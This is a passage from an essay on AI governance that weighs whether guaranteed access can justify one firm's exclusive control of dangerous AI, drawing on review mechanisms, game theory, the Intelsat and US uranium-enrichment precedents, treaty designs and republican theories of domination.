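| Cleared reviewer | A reviewer with a security clearance | The reviewer hears only the holder's side |
| Cleared advocate | The reviewer and a lawyer who represents the applicant | The lawyer cannot freely ask the applicant about it |
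| Later audit | A board that examines many refusals together | Someone refused by mistake may wait a long time |

British courts use cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases. Once an advocate has seen the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with the applicant. This is a serious handicap when the evidence is about the applicant. If an agency claims that an applicant firm's owner met a criminal in Vienna in March, the owner may be able to prove she was in hospital at the time, but the advocate may not know to ask.

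A firm accused of wrongdoing should get a security-cleared advocate and as full a summary as is safe. When the secret concerns the model, the firm can contribute less because it doesn't know what the model can do. A cleared reviewer with technical skill could try the proposed task on the holder's premises to see whether the danger is real.

A later audit would be good at detecting bias. For example, a board might find that the holder had cited secret evidence against 40% of applicants that competed with it but only 5% of the others. The Obama administration's response to a controversy over American surveillance is a loose precedent. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* describes how the administration appointed an independent board of experts to review the surveillance and made much of the information public. That board reviewed the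 government's practices but did not decide individual complaints.

The holder itself may not know the reason for a refusal. Anthropic received no written details of the concern behind the June 2026 order, so it could not have explained that concern to a customer. A reviewer would need the power to demand evidence from the government as well as from the holder. A foreign agency might still distrust a reviewer whose security clearance came from the government that wanted the agency excluded.

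### The case against a regulator

The US Supreme Court suggested in *Trinko* that courts are poorly suited to the day-to-day supervision this process requires. A specialised regulator could do more, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would do the job well.

The most serious worry is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it is supposed to supervise. A sole holder would be unusually well placed to capture its regulator, because it would employ most of the people who understood the model, and regulators might hope to work there later. The government might also rely on the model for its own security and be reluctant to confront the holder.

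Letting the industry supervise itself would make capture worse. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers police themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities laws and a government agency supervises it. They also cite the group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. A self-regulatory body for a sole holder would have only one member, so it would differ little from the company's own compliance department.

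Who pays the supervisors also matters. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise a draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers, which would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Jayapal's charter authority would be funded by fees from the companies it supervised. If there were many companies, losing one would hardly affect its budget, but a sole holder would provide all of its funding. A legislature could reduce this dependence by setting the fee for several years at a time and collecting it as a tax.

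A second enforcer would also help, because the holder would then have to capture both it and the regulator. Under Jayapal's framework, state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements. For an access duty, the refused applicant could have the right to go to court if the regulator ignored a clear violation.

Critics also say that regulators are too slow for AI. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the technology changes quickly but the structure of the industry is fairly stable, so a regulator can identify conflicts of interest in advance. This is a good defence of structural separation, because a rule against owning a testing business does not go out of date when a new model appears. It is a weaker defence of detailed rules on versions, prices and usage limits. Deadlines and penalties for holders that supplied documents late would help with those rules.

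The regulator's lack of information is harder to overcome, because the holder will always know more about its model. But an auditor can do many of the checks described here, such as timing requests, planting flaws and comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones, without understanding how the model works. Judging whether a new capability is too dangerous to share would be much harder, and for that the regulator would need independent evaluators with deep access to the model.

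Given these replies, a regulator looks useful but not especially reliable. Without one, an excluded party would have to trust the holder, which has the same information and a stronger motive to misuse it.

### Rule by informal negotiation

In June 2026 the US government supervised access to AI without a regulator of this kind. It used export controls against Anthropic, and White House officials reportedly pushed OpenAI to restrict a forthcoming model. Informal talks ended both sets of limits within weeks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, criticise it as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary administrative rules.

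The government's approach lacks transparency. When the Commerce Secretary partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, his letter praised Anthropic's "significant progress" in dealing with unspecified risks, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Another company could not tell from the letter what it would have to fix. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) compares the government's approach to its growing use of "is informed" letters, in which it tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. A customer who loses service because of such a letter may have no published rule to read or challenge.

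Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) adds that the companies had to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed, so satisfying one official might not be enough. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody had foreseen the export restrictions and that such opaque decisions conflicted with the rule of law. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reports that some AI executives who had supported deregulation now wanted formal rules.

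Informal action has the advantage of speed. A government that learns of a serious weakness may need to stop access the same day, and legislators cannot predict every danger. Negotiation also ended the June restrictions sooner than the courts probably would have.

But the customers were not part of the negotiations. Anthropic could offer the government early testing and research help in return for permission to resume service, while a customer such as a foreign bank had nothing to offer and no right to be heard. A sole holder could strike a worse bargain, in which it gives the government privileged use of its best model and the government overlooks its treatment of competitors.

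A statute could let an emergency order take effect at once but make it lapse after 14 days unless a cleared reviewer had seen the evidence and agreed. This would keep the speed and remove some of the secrecy. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under that rule someone outside the negotiations would have had to examine the government's claim by day 14 for them to continue.

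## Whether a promise of access can bind the holder towards foreign states

A household that loses its electricity for no good reason can complain to a regulator and then go to court, and the power company has to obey the ruling. A hospital that depends on a sole holder in another country has much less protection. It could sue in the holder's country, but the government there can change the law, and a judge would be unlikely to order the holder to defy an export ban. Courts in the hospital's country might rule in its favour, but they could not make the foreign holder restore its access.

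Foreign customers would therefore depend mostly on whether the holder and its government thought the promise worth keeping.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Game theorists study this problem as a *repeated game*, in which the same parties deal with each other many times and can respond to each other's past behavior. Suppose serving a foreign customer is worth *v* to the holder each year, in payments and goodwill. The holder could instead cut the customer off for a one-time gain of *g*, but the customer would then never deal with it again.

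Withholding access could bring political gains. Leicht points out that the Trump administration has threatened to withhold intelligence from other countries to break deadlocks in trade talks, and he expects some American government to use access to AI in the same way.

The holder also cares less about the future than about the present. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to each year compared with the year before. Cutting the customer off costs it δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on. These losses add up to δv/(1 − δ), so the holder keeps its promise while

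g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 9, so the holder would turn down any gain worth less than nine years of the customer's business. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 1. A government that expects to lose the next election may have a δ closer to 0.5.

The formula probably makes the promise look safer than it is. It assumes the customer leaves for good, but a customer of a sole holder has nowhere else to go. If the hospital came back after three years because it still needed protection, a holder with a δ of 0.9 would lose only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, instead of 9. The formula also treats the holder and its government as one actor, but in June 2026 the US government ordered the cut-off and Anthropic lost the customers.

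Customers can strengthen the promise by reacting together. If ten foreign customers, each worth 1, would all leave when the holder cut off one of them, the same holder would risk 90. But they would first have to agree that it had broken its promise. If it blamed a secret security threat, some of them would probably believe it.

### What an expected lead does to the promise

A holder might expect its lead to become decisive, meaning so large that it no longer needs its customers' money, equipment or goodwill. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of this each year. The relationship then has a two-thirds chance of still mattering to the holder a year later, so even though the holder is as patient as before, the weight on the future falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the limit falls from 9 to 1.5. Meanwhile g probably rises, because withholding a capability that could dominate other states is worth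 more than withholding a slightly better tool.

The promise would be even less reliable if everyone expected the holder's lead to arrive on a known date. In the last year before that date, the holder would have no future business to protect, so it would break its promise. A year earlier, customers could not deter it by threatening to leave, because they would already expect to lose the service. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so in theory the promise fails immediately. Governments do not reason this strictly, and nobody knows the date, but a customer would still have reason to worry more as the holder pulled ahead.

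Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, asks whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member of an international AI project once that member had gained such an advantage, but leaves the question open. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people are paid for.) No earlier monopoly is a direct precedent, but the United States promised equal access to two technologies it dominated, communications satellites and uranium enrichment.

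### Intelsat

The UN General Assembly's *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (December 1961) called for satellite communication to be available to all nations "on a global and non-discriminatory basis", but did not oblige anyone to provide it.

The United States was well ahead in satellite communications and could have built a system alone, but in 1964 it joined European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in founding Intelsat, an organisation that owned and managed the satellites for its members. Members invested money and paid for the capacity they used, and in return they received service, a share of the profits and free access to technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

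The American government had good reasons to share. It was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries. It also needed other countries to host ground stations and to agree to reserve radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country. Its foreign customers could therefore withhold things it wanted. It would have gained little by cutting one of them off, especially as armed forces set up their own satellites for secret messages. In the formula, v was large and g was small.

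The United States still kept control at first. Votes depended on how much each member used the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members, which required the support of at least some Europeans. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. According to Hadshar, members made most decisions unanimously in practice.

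A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had promised this renegotiation to get a quick deal in 1964, when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. Hadshar acknowledges that a country that expected its lead in AI to grow would be less willing to promise a renegotiation.

Members also accepted limits on competing with Intelsat. The first agreement ruled out regional satellite systems. Under the second, Intelsat could object to a system that would cause it "economic harm". *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus "Direct Access" To Competitive International Telecommunications Satellite Facilities* (Katkin, 2001) explains the fear that competitors would take only the most profitable business, leaving Intelsat unable to serve every country on equal terms. Katkin calls this power a veto, but Intelsat never used it, and consented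 to regional systems for Western Europe, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

Treating countries equally did not guarantee everyone within them the same access. In the United States, only Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962, could buy capacity from Intelsat, and telephone companies such as AT&T had to buy it from Comsat. In 1984 Intelsat charged Comsat $390 a month for a circuit. Comsat's total cost for the circuit was $800, and it charged the telephone companies $1,125, a price that also covered its ground stations. Several of the companies asked to buy directly from Intelsat, though AT&T opposed this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, refused, partly because the companies' own customers paid about $4,000 a month and would save only a few per cent.

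Intelsat introduced procedures for direct access in 1992. By 1998, 76 foreign countries, including Britain, had adopted it, but the FCC did not let American customers bypass Comsat this way until 1999. In 1998 the FCC had found that Comsat faced real competition on every major route, though not on routes to places such as Mauritius and New Caledonia, which no other satellite or cable served. Most American customers had therefore found other ways to do without Comsat before they got direct access. An AI treaty could create a similar gatekeeper if it promised access only to one agency in each country, because a researcher whom the agency turned down would have no claim on the holder.

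Intelsat's exclusive position ended gradually. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed competing international satellites, and a private American company launched one in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat had to lower its prices in rich countries, and because its rules barred price discrimination, poor countries paid less too. But rich members no longer gained much from supporting Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed the main American motive for doing so. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

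This history is good evidence that a dominant state can keep a promise of access for decades while it needs its customers. It is weaker evidence about dangerous AI, which would have far more military value than a telephone circuit. Hadshar replies that the United States now depends more on its allies, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands supply parts of the chip-making process that nobody else can yet provide. Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold those supplies if they were denied access, but this does little to secure access for a country like Mauritius, which has no comparable supplies to withhold.

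### Enriched uranium

Uranium enrichment is a closer analogy to dangerous AI, because the same process can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Most reactors need 2% to 4%, and weapons need more than 90%.

The US government had three uranium enrichment plants, built for national defence. According to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986), it was for years the only supplier outside the Soviet bloc. It in effect ran a results-only service, in which foreign customers sent natural uranium and got back reactor fuel without learning how to make it. By law, prices had to recover the government's costs over a reasonable period.

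The government's policy was to supply each reactor for as long as it operated and to charge foreigners on essentially the same terms as Americans. Its agreements with other countries promised "equitable access". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1975 that officials had told Congress and foreign governments this meant first come, first served.

The promise became harder to keep when demand outgrew the plants' capacity. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery and to buy for at least ten years. An official later told a Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearing that these contracts "put the onus back on the utilities". Customers who needed fuel sooner had until 30 June 1974 to sign. In late May the Atomic Energy Commission's Brussels office expected requests for seven Western European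 reactors, but by the deadline it had received requests for 33.

The Commission had by then signed contracts for reactors totaling 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. It could serve about 290,000, or 320,000 if it changed how it ran the plants, so it was at least 44,000 megawatts short. According to the Commission's account in the Gerald Ford presidential library, the 290,000 figure assumed that reactors could not reuse plutonium as fuel, because regulators had not yet approved this.

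If the Commission had strictly followed the order of application, 25 of 27 Japanese requests would have received standard contracts, but only one of the 33 from Western Europe. It moved six contracts from Japan, giving two each to France and Germany and one each to Spain and Puerto Rico. It also favoured Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier commitments. In June, while American applicants waited, it signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because the president had promised those countries fuel.

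All 15 waiting American applicants eventually received standard contracts, as did 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign applicants were offered contracts that depended on approval of plutonium reuse. President Nixon assured them that the United States would supply their fuel either way, although it had no spare capacity and no private company had committed to building a plant.

Moving the contracts helped Europeans more than Americans, and a strict queue would have disadvantaged countries that applied late. But "equitable access" stopped meaning first come, first served once there was no longer enough for everyone.

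The Commission then stopped taking long-term orders, and the government did not take them again for about five years. The government lacked the plants to supply more customers and hoped private industry would build them. It had little to gain from turning customers away. One group of companies planned a new plant and, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, was negotiating with foreign investors, who would not get access to classified technology. The repeated game leaves out this kind of failure, in which a supplier wants to keep its promise but cannot. An AI holder could fail in the same way if it promised more computing time than it had.

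Customers increasingly turned to other suppliers. France owned more than half of a new enrichment company, Eurodif, with Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran holding the rest. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands owned another, Urenco. The Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western countries. Eurodif and Urenco already had plans when the United States decided to stop taking orders, and these plans were one reason Europeans had been slow to sign American contracts. Montange's claim that the decision forced foreign governments to build competing plants is therefore too strong. GAO's view that it may have encouraged them further fits the dates better.

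The United States lost influence as well as sales. A White House paper in the Ford Library noted that the country was losing orders to Russia, France and Germany, and was also losing a dominance it wanted to keep "for national security reasons". GAO explained that a dominant supplier could press other countries to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1979 an NRC memo called efforts to win back the country's position as a reliable supplier "not encouraging". In 1985 the plants available to customers outside the Soviet bloc could produce almost twice as much as those customers needed, partly because forecasts of nuclear power had been much too high.

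Customers could punish an unreliable supplier by building their own plants, but that takes years. Suppose a customer keeps buying for five years while it builds. If each year of trade is worth v = 1 to the supplier, a supplier with a discount factor δ of 0.9 loses 5.3, compared with 9 if the customer left at once. With a δ of 0.5, it loses only 0.03 instead of 1, so the threat would hardly deter an impatient government.

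With dangerous AI, even this slow punishment conflicts with the purpose of having a sole holder, which is to prevent others from building such AI. A customer that can build its own model has some power over the holder. An effective ban on building therefore removes foreign customers' best threat, while under an ineffective ban, a broken promise may lead several of them to develop the dangerous capability.

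### Replacing the threat to build

Several proposals for AI would give foreign states another way to enforce the holder's promise. The proposals differ in who could break the arrangement and how much danger they would create.

| Device | Who could break it | What breaking it would cost | Does it spread the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty guarantee | The holder's government | Its reputation, and anything the other countries can withhold | No, if it covers only results or well-screened access |
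| Data centres abroad | The holder, its government or the host | The use of the data centre, or the host's access | Yes, if the dangerous model's weights are there |
| Split weights | A country that seizes a running copy | Its partners' cooperation | Possibly, because a group of members could rebuild the model |
| Shared off-switches | The country where the computers are | The computers, if the switch works in time | No |
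| Benefit-sharing agreement | Whoever provides the benefits | Little, unless recipients offer something in return | Money does not, but chips and training methods may |

### Treaty guarantees

A treaty could make access an obligation under international law and set up a tribunal to hear complaints. The tribunal could not send police into the holder's data centres, so it would rely on other countries to react to its rulings. They would be more likely to do so if the treaty's terms were precise. It is hard to say whether moving six contracts away from Japan broke a promise of "equitable access". If a treaty promised a fixed number of computing hours on the newest version within 30 days of its first use, customers could easily tell when the holder had broken that promise.

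Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a tentative draft treaty based largely on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy shares or stay outside.

A non-member country would be "in good standing" if it had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. It could then buy access to the models the project chose to release and receive part of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

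The voting rules would protect outsiders from some kinds of exclusion. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but removing a country's good standing would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States could not do it alone. Releasing a new model would also require two-thirds, so the United States could block it. A country could therefore stay in good standing and still receive only old models. Prices and the division of computing time are not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide them alone.

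The draft also requires a permanent agreement within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated when the American lead was expected to shrink, whereas this project's members might be renegotiating just after it had built an AGI that could make the United States much less dependent on them.

### Data centres abroad

Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap or guaranteed electricity to data centres on their territory. In return, the companies would sign contracts promising always to provide their most advanced AI. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut the power and leave it with an expensive building full of idle chips. If the US government ordered the company to withhold its AI, the government would face angry technology companies at home.

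The data centre would work like a deposit. Suppose it is worth K to the holder, which loses all of this on breaking its promise. The condition becomes

g ≤ K + δv/(1 − δ)

If K is 5 and v is 1, a holder with a δ of 0.5 would resist gains of up to 6 from breaking its promise, compared with 1 without the deposit. The deposit works even on an impatient holder because the holder loses the data centre as soon as it breaks the promise. But K falls as the chips age. If they lose half their value in two years, the limit drops to 3.5 unless the holder keeps replacing them.

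The company would bear most of this loss, while its government might get most of the gain. A government worried about a rival's military would probably tolerate complaints from technology companies for some time. Leicht wrote before the June 2026 order. In that case, a company's large foreign business did not prevent the cut-off, although it may have helped to end it.

The host could also break the bargain by demanding better terms or seizing the machines once the data centre was built. If the machines contained a dangerous model's weights, the host might become a second holder, and thieves would have another place to attack. Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centres.

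A safer arrangement would keep the dangerous model in well-guarded buildings at home and use the foreign data centre for ordinary work, such as running less dangerous models. The host could still cut the power if it lost access. This would suit countries with plenty of electricity and money for subsidies, but a poor country with neither could not offer a similar deposit.

### Split weights and shared off-switches

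Forethought also wants to stop the United States from taking over the international project. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model's weights, give each founder a part, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

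One way to divide control is to split the key that unlocks the encrypted weights. Cryptographers can hide the key at a chosen place on a curve and give each of the nine founders another point on it. They use a type of curve that any six points determine, so any six founders can work out the key together. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key lies on some curve of that type that passes through their five points.

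This would protect a stored copy well, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model. American officials who seized a data centre while the model was running might obtain the weights without asking anyone. Sealed hardware could make this harder, though a government that held the machines would have time to attack it.

Six of the other eight founders would be enough to unlock the weights without the United States. That would give them an alternative if Washington broke its promises, but they could then run the model themselves, creating a second holder. The United States might insist that its participation always be required, but it could then lock everyone else out by refusing.

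An off-switch works differently, by making the project less rewarding to seize. Suppose a takeover would be worth 20 to the United States, above the original condition's limit of 9. If the switch has a 60% chance of working before the takeover succeeds, and the United States gains nothing when the switch works, the expected gain falls to 8. That is below the limit, so the United States does better to keep the promise.

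The switch would be on computers in the country it was meant to restrain, and American engineers might find a way to disable it. It could also be used by accident. If each founder could use it alone and had a 1% chance each year of doing so by mistake, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 9%. Requiring two founders to act together would make accidents much rarer, but it might take too long in an emergency.

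Neither device would do much to help a customer that had lost access. A shutdown would not restore its service, and every hospital that still relied on the project would lose access too. Founders would therefore be reluctant to use the switch over an unfair refusal, particularly one affecting a country outside the project. That country would have no key or switch of its own.

### Benefit-sharing agreements

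A country with little bargaining power might still receive a share of what AI produces. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. Resources are the hardest to take back, because a country that has received chips and learned how to train models can continue without the holder, but they can also help that country build dangerous models. Money is much safer to share, but donors can stop paying and would usually risk little more than criticism.

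A promise of access would be more durable if the holder got something in return. Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on following safety rules, so that the holder would have something to lose by ending the agreement. A country might, for instance, agree not to train large models and to let inspectors check its data centres. This would be valuable to the holder if the country could otherwise build a competitor. But a poor country without chips or engineers would be promising not to do something it could not do anyway, so the holder would lose little by withdrawing the benefits.

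Leading states may also share benefits to win allies or find new markets. A promise based on self-interest can be reliable while the interest lasts, as with Intelsat during the Cold War, but recipients would have to consider what would happen if the donor's interests changed. A share in the holder's profits might outlast a promise of aid, but only if the holder's government continued to respect foreign ownership.

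Countries with little bargaining power would do better to ask for safe benefits early than to rely on promises of larger ones later. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. The holder could also repair a country's hospital and banking software while it still wanted that country's cooperation. If the holder later broke its promise, it could not take those repairs back, though the country would have no help with the flaws that the next model found.

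## Whether guaranteed access makes exclusive control acceptable

Suppose the holder keeps its promise of access. A foreign hospital can have the newest model scan its software at a reviewed price, and an independent body quickly corrects unfair refusals. This is optimistic, but it is a fair test, because people who still had serious complaints under these conditions would have even more if the access duty failed.

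### The argument for accepting a sole holder

The case that access is enough can be set out in four steps:

1. Excluded parties object to exclusive control because they lose the capability's benefits and the protection it could give them.
2. An enforced access duty restores both.
3. Excluded parties have no other serious complaint.
4. So they have no sufficient reason to reject exclusive control.

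An access duty would only partly restore the benefits, since screening turns away some honest applicants and a list of repairs is less useful than the model itself. A party's loss also depends on what it would have had without a sole holder. France might have built the capability itself, but Mauritius would probably have had to buy it, and in an open market nobody would have to sell to it. Mauritius could therefore be better off with a sole holder bound by an access duty than with no sole holder. Everyone also gains if the monopoly keeps the capability away from criminals.

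The argument therefore has some force, particularly for small countries. Its weak point is the claim that excluded parties have no other serious complaint.

A government might also accept the arrangement without thinking it fair. Forethought's draft for an international project offers a similar bargain, in which countries that stop training frontier models get cheap, restricted access. Forethought argues that countries would want to join because staying out could at worst mean "total disempowerment". If a country signs for that reason, its signature shows only that the alternative was worse. Forethought concedes that having a small group of founders would be "unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks there may be no other feasible way to get meaningful international control.

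A refusal does not always show that the terms are unfair either, because a government that wanted to use the model to attack its neighbours would reject even fair terms. Whether the arrangement could be justified to each party is therefore a better test than whether each party signed.

Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, suggests a "tough-luck test" for political decisions. People who lose from a decision should be able to see their loss as bad luck, not as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to them. He thinks they can if they have an equal share of control over those who decide. A clinic that has to wait while the holder deals with an emergency at another hospital can see the delay as bad luck if the clinic and the hospital both had a share in making the rules. If only the holder's country made the rules, a foreign clinic would have reason to wonder whether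 they put that country's emergencies first.

### Complaints that access does not remove

A good service can make customers more dependent. A hospital that gets reliable scans has less reason to employ its own testers, so it loses more if the scans stop. As RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out, the American order of June 2026 showed that even allies could lose a frontier model overnight. Around that time, a group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and the European Commission proposed measures to build up Europe's own AI industry. But neither Britain nor the EU had guaranteed access, so these plans and proposals do not show that they would have refused to rely on it.

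Excluded parties would also have no say in the rules. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those who are refused. An access duty can provide criteria and recourse, but somebody still has to write the criteria. On 2 June, a US executive order provided for a voluntary scheme in which American agencies would preview some models before anyone else. The threshold for which models the scheme covered was classified. By contrast, the EU's AI Act publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to examine a model. A foreign hospital with a right of appeal could complain that the holder had misapplied a rule, but it could not get the rule changed.

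Another complaint is that the holder or its government may be exaggerating when it says that the capability is too dangerous for anyone else to have. If so, other countries have given up their own projects for nothing, and good software repairs will not reveal the mistake. A broader access duty could partly answer this complaint by letting independent evaluators examine the model, though they might still meet resistance. RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

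The ban on building the capability goes further than most utility law. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones in August 2026 that AI should be more like electricity, with universal service from a publicly accountable utility, but also with the equivalent of batteries and home generators. An electricity franchise stops a second company from running wires down the street, but it need not stop a household from owning a generator. A sole holder's monopoly would stop everyone else from building a model even for their own use. There may be a good reason for this, since someone who steals a dangerous model can harm people far away. But the ban also removes a country's ability to threaten to build its own model, even if it would never have built one.

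Finally, a country might get everything it needs and still resent its inferior standing. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim against being set beneath others in a social hierarchy. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains and criticises this view. Kolodny thinks only individual people can be inferior in this sense, so the complaint would belong to citizens who had to defer to the holder's officials, not to their state. He also thinks unequal power is less objectionable if it is brief, limited, easy to escape or subject to egalitarian rules. An access duty could limit the holder's power and require it to treat customers equally, but could not make the holder easy to escape. This is probably the weakest of the complaints, because states already live with large inequalities of wealth and military power.

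### States, firms and researchers

These complaints matter more to some excluded parties than to others. The table shows how far a working access duty would answer each one.

| Complaint | States | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits and protection | Mostly answered by scans and repairs | Answered for most customers, but security testers need direct use | Answered only if they can examine the model itself |
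| A supplier that can stop | Not answered for foreign states | Answered at home, where courts can order service | Answered at home if the law forbids retaliation |
| No say in the rules | Not answered for foreign states | Not answered, though owners and staff at home can vote | Not answered, though those at home can vote |
| No way to check safety claims | Answered if their own experts get deep access | Rarely a concern | Answered if they may also publish |
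| No right to build | Not answered | Not answered, though money could compensate | Not answered |
| Inferior standing | Eased by equal rules | Minor | Eased if the holder cannot veto their work |

The argument works best for an ordinary firm in the holder's own country. A bakery depends on an electricity company that it does not control, and few people think this wrongs the bakery. If the access duty were as reliable as electricity law, the bakery would have little reason to object to buying its software repairs from a monopoly. A company that wanted to build frontier models would have a stronger complaint, because the ban would end its business. But this loss is mostly financial, and the government could compensate the company.

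Researchers are harder to satisfy with an access law. Those looking for weaknesses in the holder's safeguards need assurance that the holder can't cut off their access after an embarrassing result, and the law could provide it. It would do less for a researcher with an idea for a safer way to train models, because only the holder could train them and the researcher would have to persuade it to try the idea. If the holder ignored a good idea, everyone would be worse off.

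Even with guaranteed access, a foreign state has the strongest remaining objection to exclusive control, because an access duty can protect it but cannot make it independent of the holder. The state is responsible for its people's safety, and it may have to negotiate with the holder's government about trade or war while its hospitals rely on the holder.

### The kindly master

The most serious form of the complaint about dependence comes from republican political theory, a tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Republican theorists use *domination* to mean being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used.

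Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he can live as he pleases only while the master is willing to let him. Pettit told Persuasion that, for the Romans, having a "boss" made a person unfree. A more modern example is an employer who could fire workers for their political views but chooses not to. The workers may speak freely for years and still depend on the employer's permission.

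Pettit's account of interference includes removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a more burdensome one, and misrepresenting it. A sole holder could stop a foreign hospital's scans, continue them only if the hospital's government dropped a trade complaint, or conceal a flaw it had found. A benevolent holder would do none of this, but the hospital would still depend on the holder's goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master.

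Good intentions about safety do not remove the problem either. Pettit imagines life-savers on a beach with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim. Even if they used it only to prevent drownings, swimmers would still be at their mercy. A holder that could refuse anyone it considered dangerous would have much the same power over its applicants.

The holder might reply that it interferes with nobody, because refusing to help is different from getting in someone's way. Pettit himself gives this some support when he says that the offer of a reward people can reject only adds to their options. The holder's scans would be such an offer if hospitals were free to use another supplier. But under a sole holder, the law has already removed the other suppliers, so the hospital must take what the holder offers or do without.

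The domination objection becomes stronger as access to the AI becomes more necessary. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens people's basic liberties, such as communicating, moving home and managing their own affairs, and he allows that the list changes with technology. Losing a tool that saves a programmer an hour a week would hardly threaten these liberties. The threat would be much more plausible if banks and hospitals could not operate safely without the holder's AI.

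Pettit holds that domination of a state matters because of what it does to the people who live there. *The Domination of States* (2016) distinguishes it from the domination of individuals across borders, for example by a foreign company. A sole holder could cause both, since the company would have power over the hospital and the company's government would have power over the hospital's country. Patients in an autocracy need a safe hospital as much as anyone else, so their complaint counts even if their ruler's does not.

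Kolodny objects that on the republican view everybody is always dominated, because any group of people could in theory join forces against you. Pettit answers that a group that could form is different from an agent that already exists and can interfere with you. This distinction matters for AI. If ten independent companies in different countries sold the same capability, they might all refuse a hospital, but no single company could cut it off, whereas a sole holder would already have that power.

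Besides the number of companies, it matters which governments have power over them. Anthropic and OpenAI were competitors in June 2026, but having both as suppliers did not free foreign customers from the American government's power.

Anyone making the domination objection also has to consider attackers. If anybody could get the dangerous model, a hospital might be at the mercy of thousands of criminals instead of one well-behaved company. Pettit accepts that we need a state powerful enough to protect us from one another, even though it could then dominate us itself. His solution is to control the state, and a defender of a sole holder could similarly propose controlling the holder.

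### Does a regulator make the holder's power less arbitrary?

Public-utility law is one way to control a powerful private company. The American legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, whose work includes *The New Utilities*, has revived the public-utility idea as a way to curb corporate power. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) finds that disputes over water, finance and internet access share the problem of how to prevent "arbitrary and unaccountable control over basic infrastructure".

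This suggests a good reply to the domination objection. An electricity company can physically disconnect a household, but it may do so only for reasons in its published rules, and it must answer to a regulator if the household complains. These limits stop it from deciding at will. An enforced access duty would limit the AI holder in the same way. The life-savers would still patrol the beach, but they would have to follow a written rule about who may swim and defend their decisions to the council.

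Pettit's work supports much of this. He compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. An enforceable right to service likewise makes a hospital safer even in years when the holder has no wish to refuse it, a protection that the slave of a kind master lacks.

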